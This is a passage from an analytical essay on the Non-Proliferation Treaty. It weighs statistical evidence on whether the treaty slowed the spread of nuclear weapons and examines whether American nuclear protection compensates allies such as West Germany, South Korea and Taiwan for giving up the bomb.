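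India would have been in a similar position with China, and it refused to join the treaty. In a passage Sokolski quotes, its foreign minister complained in 1967 that India's restraint would leave it with "all the disadvantages" of a non-nuclear power. Sweden may be coming to see itself in this position too. Its likely enemy is now Russia, not Germany, and the treaty allows Russia to have nuclear weapons. Wennstrom, in *Why Sweden needs the bomb*, reports that the liberal newspaper *Dagens Nyheter* has asked whether Swedes should rely on French nuclear forces or acquire a deterrent of their own, perhaps with their Nordic neighbours.

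Arab states have a rival, Israel, outside the treaty. Verdier writes that Egypt would have pursued a bomb if not for American diplomacy, which included assurances that Israel "will not introduce" nuclear weapons into the region. The treaty now restrains Egypt but not Israel, which is presumed to have a nuclear arsenal. Verdier's model gives each country a single rival, a simplification he acknowledges, but a Middle Eastern government may worry about several. Egypt and Saudi Arabia both benefit if Iran has no bomb, and Iran benefits if Saudi Arabia and Iraq have none, especially since it fought an eight-year war with Iraq. The treaty gives Iran no comparable protection against Israel or the United States, both of which bombed its nuclear sites in June 2025. Aiken foresaw the danger of such attacks but expected the ban on new nuclear states to prevent them.

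### Waltz's case for a slow spread

Waltz's view that nuclear weapons make governments cautious implies that two armed rivals may be safer than two unarmed ones. He argued that a small arsenal can deter about as well as a large one, because the fear that even a few enemy warheads will survive is enough to stop a government from attacking. He preferred a slow spread to either a rapid one or none, because nuclear states that appear one at a time give everyone a chance to adjust. In the game, Waltz is claiming that h is negative, meaning that the wars nuclear weapons prevent outweigh the accidents and crises they cause. If h were −3, each state would get 1 if both armed and 0 if both held back, so a ban would hurt the states it was supposed to protect.

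In Diplomatic Courier in 2022, Nye described this as the hope that "nuclear porcupines" would be too cautious to behave like wolves. His "valley of vulnerability" is one answer to that hope. Sokolski adds that small arsenals are neither cheap nor obviously safe from attack. France has spent billions a year on several generations of weapons that never entirely convinced its allies. A poorer state might have a few missiles in known places, and an enemy would have good reason to destroy them early in a crisis.

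India and Pakistan both tested nuclear weapons in 1998 and fought a war around Kargil the next year. The war stayed small and neither side used a nuclear weapon, as Waltz would have expected. But Pakistan may have sent its troops across the Line of Control because it thought its bomb would limit India's response. One case is not enough to tell which effect is larger. Even a long peace would be weak evidence, because the harm that matters most is a rare disaster that may not have happened yet.

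Waltz's preference for a slow spread also partly supports the treaty's defenders, because if the ban collapsed, Aiken's scramble might produce the rapid spread that Waltz wanted to avoid. He disagreed with them more sharply over particular states. In 2012 he argued that an Iranian bomb would steady the Middle East by balancing Israel's. He therefore rejected the ban in the kind of case where it does least for the state that obeys it.

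### A gain and a fair share

Even if a state is safer under the treaty, it may still get less than a fair share of the benefits. The nuclear powers also gain from a lower risk of war, and they keep their influence over unarmed states. They did not give up much by making their promise in the Irish bargain. Aiken pointed out that a nuclear power would lose influence by giving its weapons away, so each had a selfish reason to keep them. The United States did give up some freedom by making the promise, however. It agreed to negotiate a treaty only after its plan for a jointly run NATO nuclear fleet had lost support among its allies.

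MacEntee told his cabinet colleagues that Aiken's proposal was "in principle inequitable", because it denied most states a right that the strongest were already using, and that Ireland had nothing to gain from it. Aiken had answered this complaint in 1958, saying that he was asking states to refrain voluntarily from using a right they all had, and did not mean to establish that only some states were entitled to the bomb. He wanted the ban to last only until the nuclear powers had abolished their weapons. Ireland's UN ambassador was less careful in a memorandum the next year, which asked for an agreement to ensure that the existing nuclear powers "would remain the sole possessors" of the weapons (Boland 1959). The two statements are compatible only if the nuclear powers eventually abolish their weapons.

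How much a state gains also depends on what the treaty is compared with. Aiken compared a ban on new nuclear states with a world in which anyone could build a bomb, and by that standard most states do well. Trivedi compared it with a treaty under which every state, including the nuclear powers, stopped making nuclear weapons. By that standard the non-nuclear-weapon states did badly, since they gave up the same option as they would have under his treaty and got less in return. Burns thought the nuclear powers would refuse to disarm. If they would also have refused to stop production, the NPT may have been the best treaty available, but only because the states that gained most from its unequal terms were strong enough to reject better ones.

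## Evidence that the treaty has limited the spread of nuclear weapons

The NPT can make states without the bomb safer only if it stops others from building one. Its defenders often point to old forecasts that never came true. In March 1963 President Kennedy said that 15, 20 or 25 states might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s. Ford recalls in New Paradigms Forum's *Evaluating the NPT* that most observers in 1961 also expected the number to rise sharply. Four states had the bomb when Kennedy spoke, and nine have it today. In *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?*, a 2021 essay for the Washington think tank CSIS, Danny Bressler notes that dozens of states could now build a bomb but few have done so.

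The gap between forecast and outcome proves little about the treaty, because some forecasts failed before it existed. Potter (2010), in *The NPT & the sources of nuclear restraint*, cites a 1957 American intelligence estimate that named ten leading candidates for the bomb. Its analysts expected Sweden to produce a weapon in about 1961 and thought Japan would probably seek a weapons programme within a decade. Neither had happened by the time the NPT opened for signature in 1968. The analysts had overestimated how many governments wanted the bomb or how fast they could build it, and such forecasts would have failed even without a treaty.

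Nuclear weapons have spread more slowly since 1970. Five states tested their first bombs between 1945 and 1964, and Israel probably had its first by about 1967. Since 1970, only India, South Africa, Pakistan and North Korea have built their first bombs. But some slowing was likely even without the treaty, because the great powers had the most money and scientists and went first.

### States that never wanted the bomb

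A better test compares members of the treaty with states outside it. But governments choose whether to join, and those with no interest in the bomb have the least reason to refuse. Potter describes a study by Christopher Way and Karthika Sasikumar of when states joined between 1968 and 2000. States with peaceful surroundings, or without the money or technology for a bomb, joined fairly quickly, while those that would give up more by renouncing the bomb took longer.

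This pattern can make a useless treaty look effective. Suppose twenty states out of a hundred want the bomb, and each of them has a 10 percent chance of pursuing it in any year. The other eighty never pursue it. Ten of the twenty join the treaty, as do seventy-five of the eighty, and joining changes nobody's behaviour. The yearly rate of pursuit among the 85 members is then 10 × 0.10 / 85, or 1.2 percent. Among the 15 non-members it is 10 × 0.10 / 15, or 6.7 percent, which is almost six times as high.

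Bressler's second essay, *Statistically Identifying the NPT's Effect on Nuclear Proliferation* (CSIS), explains why the data cannot simply be used to separate states that never wanted a bomb from those that did. Some governments join gladly because they never wanted one. Others want one but join under pressure from allies, or to get civil technology, and then find that inspections and the threat of sanctions put a weapons programme out of reach. A new government may also regret its predecessor's decision to join but fear that expelling the inspectors would reveal its plans. Iran may be such a case, since it ratified the treaty under the shah, nine years before the revolution. All these governments have reason to say they never wanted a bomb.

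### Comparing similar states

Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu tried to correct for this in *Do Arms Control Treaties Work?* (2016), using data for 1970 to 2000. They first estimated how likely each country was to ratify the treaty, given its measurable characteristics. They then matched members with non-members that were otherwise similar in their statistical model, treating each country in each year as a separate observation. In a regression on the matched sample, members had an estimated 1.14 percent chance of pursuing nuclear weapons in a given year, compared with 6.65 percent for non-members. Bressler considers this the most advanced attempt to measure the treaty's effect.

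If these rates stayed constant and each year were independent of the last, the chance of pursuing the bomb at least once in ten years would be:

- for a member, 1 − (1 − 0.0114)^10, or about 11 percent;
- for a non-member, 1 − (1 − 0.0665)^10, or about 50 percent.

These ten-year figures are probably too high for both groups. Weapons programmes usually last several years, so a state pursuing the bomb this year is likely to have pursued it last year too.

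The rate for non-members also cannot show what every member would do without the treaty. Applied to all of the treaty's more than 180 non-nuclear-weapon states, it would mean that about half of them would seek the bomb within a decade. Harald Müller and Andreas Schmidt, whose count Potter cites, found only 36 states that had engaged in any nuclear weapons activity since the nuclear age began. Applying the rate makes more sense for states with some real prospect of wanting a bomb than for states like Senegal.

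In the example of a hundred states, matching would compare the ten members that want the bomb with the ten non-members that want it. Both groups would pursue it at 10 percent a year, and the treaty's apparent effect would vanish. Fuhrmann and Lupu could not observe what governments wanted, so they matched states on characteristics they could measure. If two countries face similar threats and have similar industries but one government secretly wants a bomb more, the method treats them as alike.

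They also tested how strong such a hidden difference would have to be to overturn their result. Bressler reports that the bias would have to be quite large to reverse the direction of the effect. A smaller bias could still exaggerate a real effect, so the test supports the direction of the result more than its size. A government's wish for the bomb could also have a large influence, since it affects both whether the state joins the treaty and whether it starts a weapons programme.

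Fuhrmann and Lupu reviewed thirteen earlier statistical studies. Six found that treaty membership was associated with less proliferation, and seven found mixed results or no significant relationship. Those seven could easily have missed an effect, because so few states have built a bomb. Governments also hide their programmes, and researchers disagree about when some of them began and ended. Changing a few of these dates can change a study's conclusion.

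Some of the disagreement may be about which stage of a weapons programme the treaty affects. Potter reports that Dong-Joon Jo and Erik Gartzke found members only slightly less likely to pursue weapons, and that they thought the technology the treaty helps to spread offset this benefit. Philipp Bleek found no effect on whether states started weapons programmes, but found that members were less likely to finish them. Fuhrmann and Lupu found that the treaty reduced both the pursuit and the acquisition of weapons.

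Bressler doubts that statistics can ever settle the matter. The ideal experiment would compare the actual world with one in which the treaty never existed. Failing that, researchers would need something close to a lottery that made some states members and left others out, but there was none. Bressler suggests that the treaty's effect may be what the economists Joshua Angrist and Jörn-Steffen Pischke call a "fundamentally unidentified question", one that the available data cannot answer however carefully researchers analyse them. The 2016 study still rules out the simplest version of the sceptics' argument, in which measurable differences explain the whole gap between members and non-members.

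### What inspections have achieved

It is easier to find out how the treaty restrains particular states than to measure its total effect. According to Bressler, no country has produced nuclear weapons while subject to the treaty and its safeguards. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined. South Africa built its bombs before joining in 1991, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested its first bomb in 2006. This record is partly due to selection, because several of the states that most wanted a bomb stayed out.

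Iraq, a member, also came close to breaking the record. Inspectors missed its secret programme, which ended with Iraq's defeat in the 1991 Gulf War and came to light only afterwards. Bressler reports that Iraq had a weapon design and about 36 kilograms of weapons-grade uranium; the IAEA counts 25 kilograms as enough for a bomb. Iraq may have been less than a year from a test.

The IAEA responded by looking for hidden facilities as well as checking declared ones. In 1997 it approved the Additional Protocol, a voluntary agreement that gives inspectors wider access, and 133 countries had concluded one by the time Bressler wrote. Inspectors still largely missed a Syrian facility that Israel bombed in 2007. They did better in Iran, where a series of IAEA reports from 2003 described much of a programme that other governments had known little about. They also supervised the dismantling of Iraq's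 nuclear facilities in the 1990s and checked Libya's after it gave up its programme in 2003.

The IAEA was carrying out some inspections before the NPT took effect in 1970, but Potter thinks it extremely doubtful that anything like the present worldwide system would have developed without the treaty. This is good evidence that the treaty makes a secret programme harder and riskier. We cannot infer from it how many governments decided against trying, because a government that never starts for fear of discovery leaves the same record as one that was never interested.

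### Other explanations for restraint

Sceptics such as Jacques Hymans, whose work Potter discusses, think the treaty appears successful mainly because few leaders have wanted the weapons it forbids. If the treaty were the main cause of restraint, Hymans argues, many more states should have built the bomb before it had a wide membership. This has some force, but the technology was new then and only a few countries had the industry for it. Countries may have held back in 1955 because they lacked the means, which some of them had by 1985.

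Etel Solingen studied nine states in East Asia and the Middle East and found that most decisions to forgo nuclear weapons, including those of Japan, South Korea and Taiwan, came before ratification. She gives more weight to domestic politics, arguing that governments that depend on trade and foreign investment tend to avoid nuclear weapons because a programme would endanger both. The timing is weaker evidence against the treaty's influence than it seems, since a government can change its plans when it expects a treaty. In 1963 Sweden's prime minister already hoped that an agreement would spare him the decision on whether to build a bomb. The economic explanation is also hard to separate from the treaty, because building a bomb harms trade more when it breaks a promise that nearly every trading partner has also made.

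Potter's own research on Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine, which inherited Soviet nuclear weapons in 1991, found that the treaty was only a secondary influence on their decisions to give the weapons up. Ukraine's leaders worried more about economic collapse and Crimean separatism, problems that nuclear weapons could not solve, and knew they would lose foreign money and technology if they kept the weapons. Belarus's leader, Stanislav Shushkevich, was a nuclear physicist who thought the weapons immoral and unnecessary. In Kazakhstan, American officials argued that the country's civil nuclear industry depended on its having no nuclear weapons.

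The research centre where Potter worked also commissioned studies of thirteen countries, including Iran, Japan, Saudi Arabia and Ukraine, to judge whether any would seek the bomb in the following decade. The studies found this unlikely in every case, and none of the thirteen has built one since. They also found little evidence that one new nuclear state would set off a chain of others. This weakens the defence based on Aiken's prediction of a scramble, because if most states would not copy a neighbour's bomb, the treaty has prevented fewer bombs than his prediction implies. Some states do copy their neighbours, as Pakistan did after India's first test.

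In five of the countries (Japan, South Africa, South Korea, Turkey and Ukraine), the studies found that the treaty helped indirectly, by strengthening the position of officials who opposed a bomb in domestic debates. An official can argue that a weapons programme would break the law and bring in inspectors, which is harder for a rival to dismiss than a general preference for restraint. The treaty mattered less in Australia, Syria and Venezuela. Potter concludes that the NPT has "more likely than not" slowed the spread of nuclear weapons, and that it both restrains members and attracts states already inclined towards restraint.

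### Trust in other members

Jeffrey Kaplow's *Signing Away the Bomb* (2022) explains how a treaty with no enforcement machinery of its own might still restrain states interested in the bomb. In the chapter *Compliance*, Kaplow argues that each member is willing to keep its promise only as long as others keep theirs, and that it judges their reliability by the treaty's record. Several years with few violations make further violations less likely, while widespread cheating would encourage more. Kaplow supports this with statistical tests on members' weapons programmes and with the history of Japan's thinking about a bomb.

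The chapter *Membership* (2022) applies a similar argument to joining. Kaplow finds that states were more likely to join when the treaty looked effective, judging by how many others had joined, how strong the inspections were and whether violators faced consequences. American pressure does not explain changes in membership over time well. If that is right, at least some members were reluctant to give up the bomb and needed to know that others would do the same. The finding also makes cause and effect harder to separate, because the treaty's success both attracts members and results from having them.

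If Kaplow's argument is right, there is a limit to what Fuhrmann and Lupu's comparison can measure. The treaty already existed for all the non-members in their data, and many of those states' neighbours had joined it. If a neighbour's promise made a non-member less anxious to get a bomb, the treaty restrained that state too, but this effect would not be included in the comparison. The treaty's true effect could therefore be larger than the measured one, whereas hidden differences in what governments want would probably make it smaller than measured.

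Even the sorting of states that sceptics emphasize can be useful. In a conference paper, Kaplow (2015) used membership of nonproliferation agreements to estimate how strongly each state favoured nonproliferation. A state's pattern of memberships significantly affected whether other governments made sacrifices to act against it when it sought nuclear weapons. Agreements that did not directly change any member's behaviour could still help governments decide where such sacrifices were worthwhile.

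Membership also has a drawback for nonproliferation. Kaplow (2022), in *Latency*, finds that it increases states' underlying ability to build a bomb quickly, because the treaty promises them civil nuclear technology. A member may be less likely to start a weapons programme but closer to a bomb if it does. In the book's *Conclusion* (2022), Kaplow warns that faith in the treaty could create a false sense of security, and that signs of weakness in it could lead some states to seek the bomb.

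In *The Changing Face of Nuclear Proliferation* (2024), Kaplow built statistical models of proliferation from one period at a time and tested how well they predicted events in other periods. The causes of proliferation had shifted over the nuclear age, so an older estimate for 1970 to 2000 may not describe the treaty's effect now. Nearly every state has since joined, which leaves very few non-members for a new comparison. After the 2026 review conference failed, Kingston Reif of the research organisation RAND wrote in War on the Rocks that the treaty's long-term health could not be taken for granted. On Kaplow's account, however, a confirmed secret programme in a member state should do more damage than a failed conference, which is not a violation.

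### How much credit the treaty deserves

Most of the treaty's members probably refrained from building nuclear weapons because they lacked the interest or the means. Among the few dozen states that might have wanted a bomb and could have built one, the treaty worked alongside alliances and sanctions. CSIS's *Will Nuclear Weapons Make A Comeback?* credits a combination of treaties, American security commitments and tough penalties. Bell et al. (2023) give much of the credit to the United States, which used sanctions to deter some states from starting programmes, gained leverage over others through their civil nuclear industries and persuaded reluctant governments to join the NPT.

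The effect of sanctions is as hard to assess as the treaty's. Governments that give up their plans because they fear sanctions never suffer them, so the sanctions actually imposed fall mostly on the states that fear them least. The effects of the treaty and sanctions also overlap, since inspections can supply evidence of a violation and the treaty gives other governments a legal reason to punish it, so adding up separate percentages for each would be misleading.

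A rough calculation gives a sense of how many attempts the treaty has prevented. Among thirty states that might want a bomb, the rates Fuhrmann and Lupu estimated imply that about 15 would pursue one within ten years if they were outside the treaty, and about 3 if they were members. If half of the gap between the yearly rates comes from hidden differences between the states, members would have a yearly rate of 3.9 percent without the treaty, and about 10 of the thirty would pursue a bomb. The treaty would then have prevented about 7 attempts, rather than the 12 it would have prevented if it accounted for the whole gap. The half is only a guess, and most programmes end well before they produce a weapon, so the treaty would have prevented fewer bombs than attempts. But even one or two fewer nuclear states in a tense region would substantially benefit their neighbours.

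This evidence supports a moderate form of the security defense, but it does not show that the treaty had to be unequal to work. The studies measure the effect of joining the NPT as it is, so we cannot tell from them whether a more equal treaty, such as the one Trivedi wanted, would have restrained other states just as well.

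## Whether nuclear protection compensates allies that give up the bomb

A state whose rival already has nuclear weapons gains little from a ban on new ones, but an alliance can protect it. West Germany faced a nuclear-armed Soviet Union without a bomb of its own, and Japan has three nuclear-armed neighbours, but the United States promised to defend both, with nuclear weapons if necessary. This is called extended deterrence, or the nuclear umbrella. Defenders of the NPT see this protection as compensation for allies that give up the bomb.

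There is no official list of the states under nuclear protection. NATO covers 29 members that have no nuclear weapons of their own, out of 32 in total. The United States has made similar promises to Japan, South Korea and Australia, and Russia has made one to Belarus, which brings the count to 33. A few of Russia's other treaty allies may also qualify. The 33 make up fewer than one in five of the NPT's non-nuclear-weapon states, and are far fewer than Singh implied in 1998, when he counted all the Americas as protected.

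### How a nuclear power makes the promise believable

A government can plausibly threaten nuclear war when its own survival is at stake. Van Hooft (2026) explains in *Nonproliferation and strategic stability as US extended nuclear deterrence erodes* that making the threat for an ally is harder, because a war that endangers the ally's existence need not endanger the protector's. The United States is also an ocean away from most of its allies and could stay out of their wars. European doubts about American protection grew after 1957, when the launch of Sputnik showed that Soviet missiles would be able to reach American cities.

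The United States used several means to make its promise more believable. It made the promise in public treaties, so breaking it would damage America's reputation. It stationed thousands of soldiers where an invading army would meet them, so Washington could hardly avoid being drawn in. It kept nuclear weapons on allied soil, and NATO's Nuclear Planning Group let allies see the plans for using them and comment on targets. The United States also built smaller nuclear weapons to give a president options between surrender and all-out war, and looked for ways to limit damage to its own cities, including missile defenses and weapons aimed at enemy missiles.

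Some of the measures the United States uses to protect its allies make other countries less safe. China and Russia fear that American missile defenses and accurate weapons could leave them unable to retaliate, and van Hooft writes that they have developed new missiles in response. Protecting allies so that they don't build nuclear weapons can therefore lead the nuclear powers to expand their own arsenals.

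A promise can also deter an enemy without satisfying an ally. Suppose an attacker would gain 10 from a conquest and lose 200 in a nuclear war. Any chance of American retaliation above 5 percent should deter it. The ally needs a higher chance than that. In the game between two rivals, a state facing an armed rival gets −5 without a bomb and −2 with one. If the ally thinks its protector would stand by it with probability p, and that this would cancel the rival's advantage, its payoff without a bomb becomes −5(1 − p), which is better than −2 only if p is above 60 percent. Denis Healey, Britain's defence secretary in the late 1960s, thought the gap was even wider, saying that it took 5 percent credibility to deter the Russians but 95 percent to reassure the Europeans.

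The ally also gives up some control over its fate. Its protector decides when to start a nuclear war that might be fought on the ally's territory, and can drag the ally into its conflicts. The Stimson Center's *Fit for Purpose?* surveyed foreign policy elites in 24 allied countries in 2025 and found that they feared this kind of entrapment as much as abandonment.

Norway and Sweden offer a rough test of whether an American promise of nuclear protection can replace a bomb. Norway was a founding member of NATO in 1949, while Sweden stayed neutral and kept a weapons programme until 1972. Verdier attributes the difference to the American umbrella, which he treats as an extra benefit for states that the treaty alone would not satisfy. But van Hooft lists Norway among the countries that considered or began a weapons programme, and Sweden gave up its own without joining an alliance. Sweden has had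 the same promise as Norway since it joined NATO in 2024, and its debate about French protection or a Nordic bomb suggests that the promise does not end interest in alternatives.

### Protection as leverage

Gerzhoy (2015) argues in *Alliance Coercion and Nuclear Restraint* that a protector's guarantee may not be enough to stop an ally from seeking a bomb, and that the protector may also have to threaten to abandon the ally. In *Article Review 50*, a review of Gerzhoy's article, Miller (2016) explains the reasoning. An ally in danger can never be certain that its protector will keep its word, so it will want a bomb as insurance. To stop it, the protector threatens to withdraw if the ally pursues a bomb, and promises to stay if it does not. The threat works only if the ally depends heavily on its protector.

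Gerzhoy studies West Germany between 1954 and 1969. American officials worried that later chancellors might not feel bound by the country's 1954 promise. The Wilson Center's *The Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty and the German Nuclear Question Part 1* includes a British record of a September 1962 conversation in which President Kennedy said that if Germany began a weapons programme, the United States "might even have to 'haul out'" of Europe. Kennedy also backed the Multilateral Force, the jointly run NATO nuclear fleet, partly to give the Germans less reason to want their own weapons. When the Johnson administration dropped the fleet, Miller notes, the West German government showed some interest in a bomb again.

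How far the Germans would have gone is uncertain. In 1963, American intelligence analysts saw no sign of plans for an independent weapon, and the embassy in Bonn had reported the year before that some leaders merely kept the idea at the back of their minds. American pressure alone also cannot explain when West Germany signed the treaty. Chancellor Kurt Kiesinger never approved it, and conservatives feared that signing would leave the country "defenseless" against Moscow, according to the National Security Archive. Payne (2026), in *German Nuclear Independence from Washington?*, writes that the decision came only with the election of September 1969, which made Willy Brandt chancellor. Brandt had led the treaty's supporters, and his government signed it that November.

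The United States first weakened its protection of South Korea and then used what remained as leverage. In 1970 the Nixon administration decided to withdraw an army division, about 20,000 of the 63,000 American troops there. *The United States and South Korea's Nuclear Weapons Program, 1974-1976, Part I* (Burr, 2017) reports that the decision helped persuade President Park Chung-hee to start a secret weapons programme. Park reportedly told his scientists to build bombs by 1977, and his government arranged to buy a French plant that could extract plutonium from spent reactor fuel. A senior American official told South Korea's ambassador that the plant could produce 20 kilograms of plutonium in a year of uninterrupted operation, enough for about three bombs of the type dropped on Nagasaki.

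South Korea ratified the NPT in April 1975, partly because Canada would not sell it a reactor otherwise. The historical study *Falling-out of Nuclear Suppliers* quotes an interview two months later in which Park told the *Washington Post* that his country would have to develop its own nuclear capability if the American umbrella were removed. In *Memorandum From Jan Lodal and David Elliott*, two White House aides told Secretary of State Henry Kissinger that officials wanted to warn Seoul that it could lose American nuclear assistance over the French plant, including a pending loan for its second American-built power reactor. In another memo, published by the National Security Archive, American officials also linked the plant to security ties and saw "an element of bluff" in South Korea's refusal to cancel it.

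The pressure worked for a while. Park gave up the French deal and suspended the programme in 1976, according to a 1978 CIA report reviewed in Hayes and Moon's *Park Chung Hee, the CIA, and the Bomb*. But President Carter then planned to withdraw all American ground troops, and South Korean interest revived. At a meeting in 1977, according to Lanoszka's *Atomic Assurance* (2018), a South Korean nuclear scientist asked the American ambassador for the same nuclear umbrella that Japan had. The ambassador was baffled, because South Korea already had one, with American nuclear weapons on its soil. Carter eventually dropped the withdrawal, though South Korean violations of inspection rules continued into the early 1980s.

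Taiwan depended on the United States even more. In 1972 American intelligence judged that Taiwan intended to develop the ability to build and test a bomb (Burr 2007, *U.S. Opposed Taiwanese Bomb during 1970s*). American officials confronted Taiwan's government in 1976, 1977 and 1978, sent inspection teams and insisted that its main nuclear institute change its research. Premier Chiang Ching-kuo complained that Washington was treating Taiwan "in a fashion which few other countries would tolerate", but in September 1978 he promised that Taiwan had no intention of developing a nuclear weapon. Chiang knew that Washington was negotiating to end official relations, but Carnegie Endowment (2007) points out that the island would still need American security guarantees and arms. Three months after his promise, President Carter announced that the United States would recognise the government in Beijing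 and end its defense treaty with Taiwan.

Reassurance and threats can both keep an ally from building a bomb, but only reassurance compensates it. In the game, reassurance raises p, which improves the ally's payoff without a bomb, while a threat lowers its payoff with one. If the ally would lose troops, loans and trade worth a further 2 by building a bomb, its payoff with the bomb falls from −2 to −4, and it will abstain whenever p is above 20 percent. A protector can therefore restrain an ally that hardly trusts it. Such an ally abstains because the threat has made having a bomb worse, and protection may compensate it for very little of what it gave up.

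Lanoszka doubts that threats of abandonment work well, because an ally that wants a bomb for fear of being abandoned should want it more once its protector threatens to leave. He thinks protectors do better by exploiting an ally's dependence on their money and technology. A threat to leave might still work, because a bomb takes years to build and the ally would have neither the bomb nor the protector in the meantime. The South Korean case does not show which kind of pressure works better, since American officials used loans and the alliance as leverage at the same time.

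### What comparisons of allies have found

Most statistical work supports the view that protection reduces demand for nuclear weapons. In *Security Guarantees and Allied Nuclear Proliferation* (2013), Bleek and Lorber compared many countries and also studied South Korea from the late 1960s to the mid-1980s. They found that states with security guarantees were significantly less inclined to seek the bomb. In *When Nuclear Umbrellas Work*, Narang found that allies were less likely to pursue nuclear weapons, and spent less on defense, when their alliance with a nuclear power had more precise terms and closer military cooperation.

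Researchers disagree about which part of the protection matters. In *Security Commitments and Nuclear Proliferation* (2014), Dan Reiter tested alliances, foreign nuclear weapons and foreign troops separately. He found strong evidence that foreign nuclear weapons stationed in a state reduced its motive to proliferate, very limited evidence that alliances did, and none that troops did. Lanoszka argues that allies watch the troops even more closely than the nuclear weapons, and that a large troop withdrawal is what leads them to consider a bomb.

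The two results may be compatible. A protector tends to send troops where the danger is greatest, and danger also makes a state want a bomb, so a comparison between countries could find no benefit from troops even if they reassure every ally that hosts them. Lanoszka follows the same countries over time and looks at what happens when troops leave, and South Korea's behaviour after 1970 fits his account well. In a review, the historian Hal Brands asks how much of the restraint of front-line allies came from the guarantee and how much from the forces behind it (Maddux and Macdonald 2017, *Article Review Forum 68*). West Germany and South Korea received both together, so their histories cannot easily separate the effects of each.

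The measures that reassure an ally may also differ from those that deter its enemies. Matthew Fuhrmann and Todd Sechser, writing for LSE (2014), identified 23 publicly known deployments of nuclear weapons abroad between 1945 and 2000. They found that alliance guarantees deter attacks, but that stationing nuclear weapons on the ally's territory adds little deterrence. If Reiter is also right, the bombs in Europe have done more to reassure their hosts than to deter Moscow, which roughly fits Healey's remark.

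Simple counts of allies make nuclear protection look much less effective at keeping them from seeking the bomb. By Gerzhoy's count, 12 of 27 American clients explored or pursued nuclear weapons during the Cold War, and Britain and France built them. Lanoszka adds that 5 of 14 NATO allies had at least considered a bomb by the 1970s, compared with 1 of 7 members of the Soviet-led Warsaw Pact. But the United States often protected states because they were in danger, and without that protection many of them would have had strong reasons to want a bomb.

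The counts do refute the stronger claim that a solid guarantee removes the wish for a bomb. Monteiro and Debs (2014), in *The Strategic Logic of Nuclear Proliferation*, argue that only very powerful states and weak states without ironclad guarantees decide that they need one. Miller objects that West Germany was interested even though it had perhaps the strongest American commitment ever given, with hundreds of thousands of troops on its soil and access to American nuclear weapons. Gerzhoy's theory explains this interest better, though Miller asks why allies that expect coercion would start a programme at all. He suggests that Washington had no reputation for punishing proliferators until the 1970s.

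### The states without a protector

The compensation argument is incomplete as a defense of the whole treaty, because the NPT contains no promise of protection. The main alliances are also older than the treaty. The United States helped to found NATO in 1949 to contain the Soviet Union, a few months before the first Soviet nuclear test. Allies that signed the NPT two decades later therefore got little new protection in return, and at most avoided losing what they already had.

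Tannenwald lists the unequal benefits of deterrence first among the grievances of states without nuclear weapons. Some states own the weapons, others rely on an ally's, and the rest "must put their faith in norms, law, and morality". The protected states form a third class that Article IX does not mention. Belgium and Indonesia both promise not to acquire nuclear weapons, but Belgium hosts American bombs and helps plan for their use.

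Unprotected states have some written assurances. The nuclear powers have promised, with exceptions, not to use nuclear weapons against non-nuclear members of the treaty. In 1994, Russia, the United States and Britain gave Ukraine more specific assurances, promising to respect its borders. None of them promised to fight for Ukraine, and Russia broke its promise in 2014 and again in 2022.

A better argument is that the umbrella benefits everyone. Van Hooft thinks American guarantees made the NPT possible, because they made European allies willing to go without the bomb, which allowed Washington and Moscow to agree on the treaty. If so, unprotected states such as Indonesia and Ghana also gain from the protection of West Germany and Japan, because each new nuclear state would have made a world war more likely. This benefit is real, but it belongs to the security defense. An unprotected state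 gets the benefit even if no one would defend it, and it also has to live with the larger arsenals that extended deterrence encourages.

### Whether stationing weapons with allies breaks the treaty

The third class also creates a legal problem. The United States has shared nuclear weapons with NATO allies in some form since 1954, and *The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty's Gordian Knot* (Hood 2026) lists Belgium, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands and Turkey as the present hosts. American forces control the weapons in peacetime. In a war, NATO policy would allow the hosts' crews to use them, and the crews train for this. Van Hooft says that both the American president and European leaders would have to give permission. Russia began a similar arrangement with Belarus in 2023, and President Putin defended it by saying that the United States had done the same for decades.

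Many members of the treaty think these arrangements break the bans in Articles I and II on transferring nuclear weapons or control over them. Whether they do depends largely on what "transfer" means. If it means moving something from one place to another, putting an American bomb in Belgium is a transfer. NATO governments say that a transfer takes place only when control changes hands, which does not happen while American forces keep the bomb. The word "control" is no clearer, because a government in the Nuclear Planning Group has some influence over the weapons but cannot direct their use by itself.

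Alberque (2017) found that American and Soviet negotiators wrote the text together so that it would be compatible with NATO's arrangements. His finding badly weakens Russia's recent accusation that NATO is violating the treaty, since Moscow helped write it. It is a weaker reply to states that took no part in the superpowers' private talks. Hood, an international lawyer, examined the negotiating records and the members' later conduct. She found that states disagreed about what these articles meant when they concluded the treaty and have never settled the question.

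Hood reaches a firm answer only on wartime use. The United States has argued that the NPT would not apply in a war, so allied crews could then take control of the weapons. Hood replies that nothing in the text ends the treaty when war breaks out. A state would also have much less need of the withdrawal procedure in Article X if its duties lapsed in wartime. If she is right, the crews are training for something the treaty forbids. Hood also thinks critics now have a better case against nuclear sharing as a whole under Article VI than under Articles I and II.

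### Doubts about American protection

Nuclear protection is weaker compensation if allies doubt it, and many have begun to. Van Hooft reported that by June 2026 the Trump administration had told European allies to take over Europe's conventional defense, threatened to annex Greenland, which belongs to NATO member Denmark, and gone to war with Iran without notifying its allies. It then threatened to leave NATO after they declined to send their navies to the Persian Gulf. Its defense strategy still promised Europe nuclear protection, but Lanoszka's account of what reassures allies implies that this promise will do little if American troops leave.

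American voters may not support the promise either. *Americans Hesitant to Use Nuclear Weapons to Defend Allies*, from the Chicago Council on Global Affairs, reports that 44 percent would support a nuclear response to a nuclear attack on a NATO ally, compared with 72 percent for such an attack on the United States. A president need not follow opinion polls in a crisis, and 44 percent is well above the 5 percent that Healey thought would deter the Russians, though well below the 95 percent he thought it would take to reassure the Europeans.

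Europeans have turned to France and Britain. In March 2026 President Macron announced a policy of "forward deterrence", under which France will enlarge its arsenal and hold exercises with several allies. France, Britain and Germany are also coordinating in pairs. France's promise is more believable than America's in one respect, because France is closer to the danger and would find it harder to stay out of a European war. But its arsenal is far smaller, and an Estonian government might doubt that France would risk its own destruction to defend Estonia, just as earlier Europeans doubted the United States. CSIS's *What Allies Want* describes the risk that preparing for a US departure will persuade Washington that Europe no longer needs American protection.

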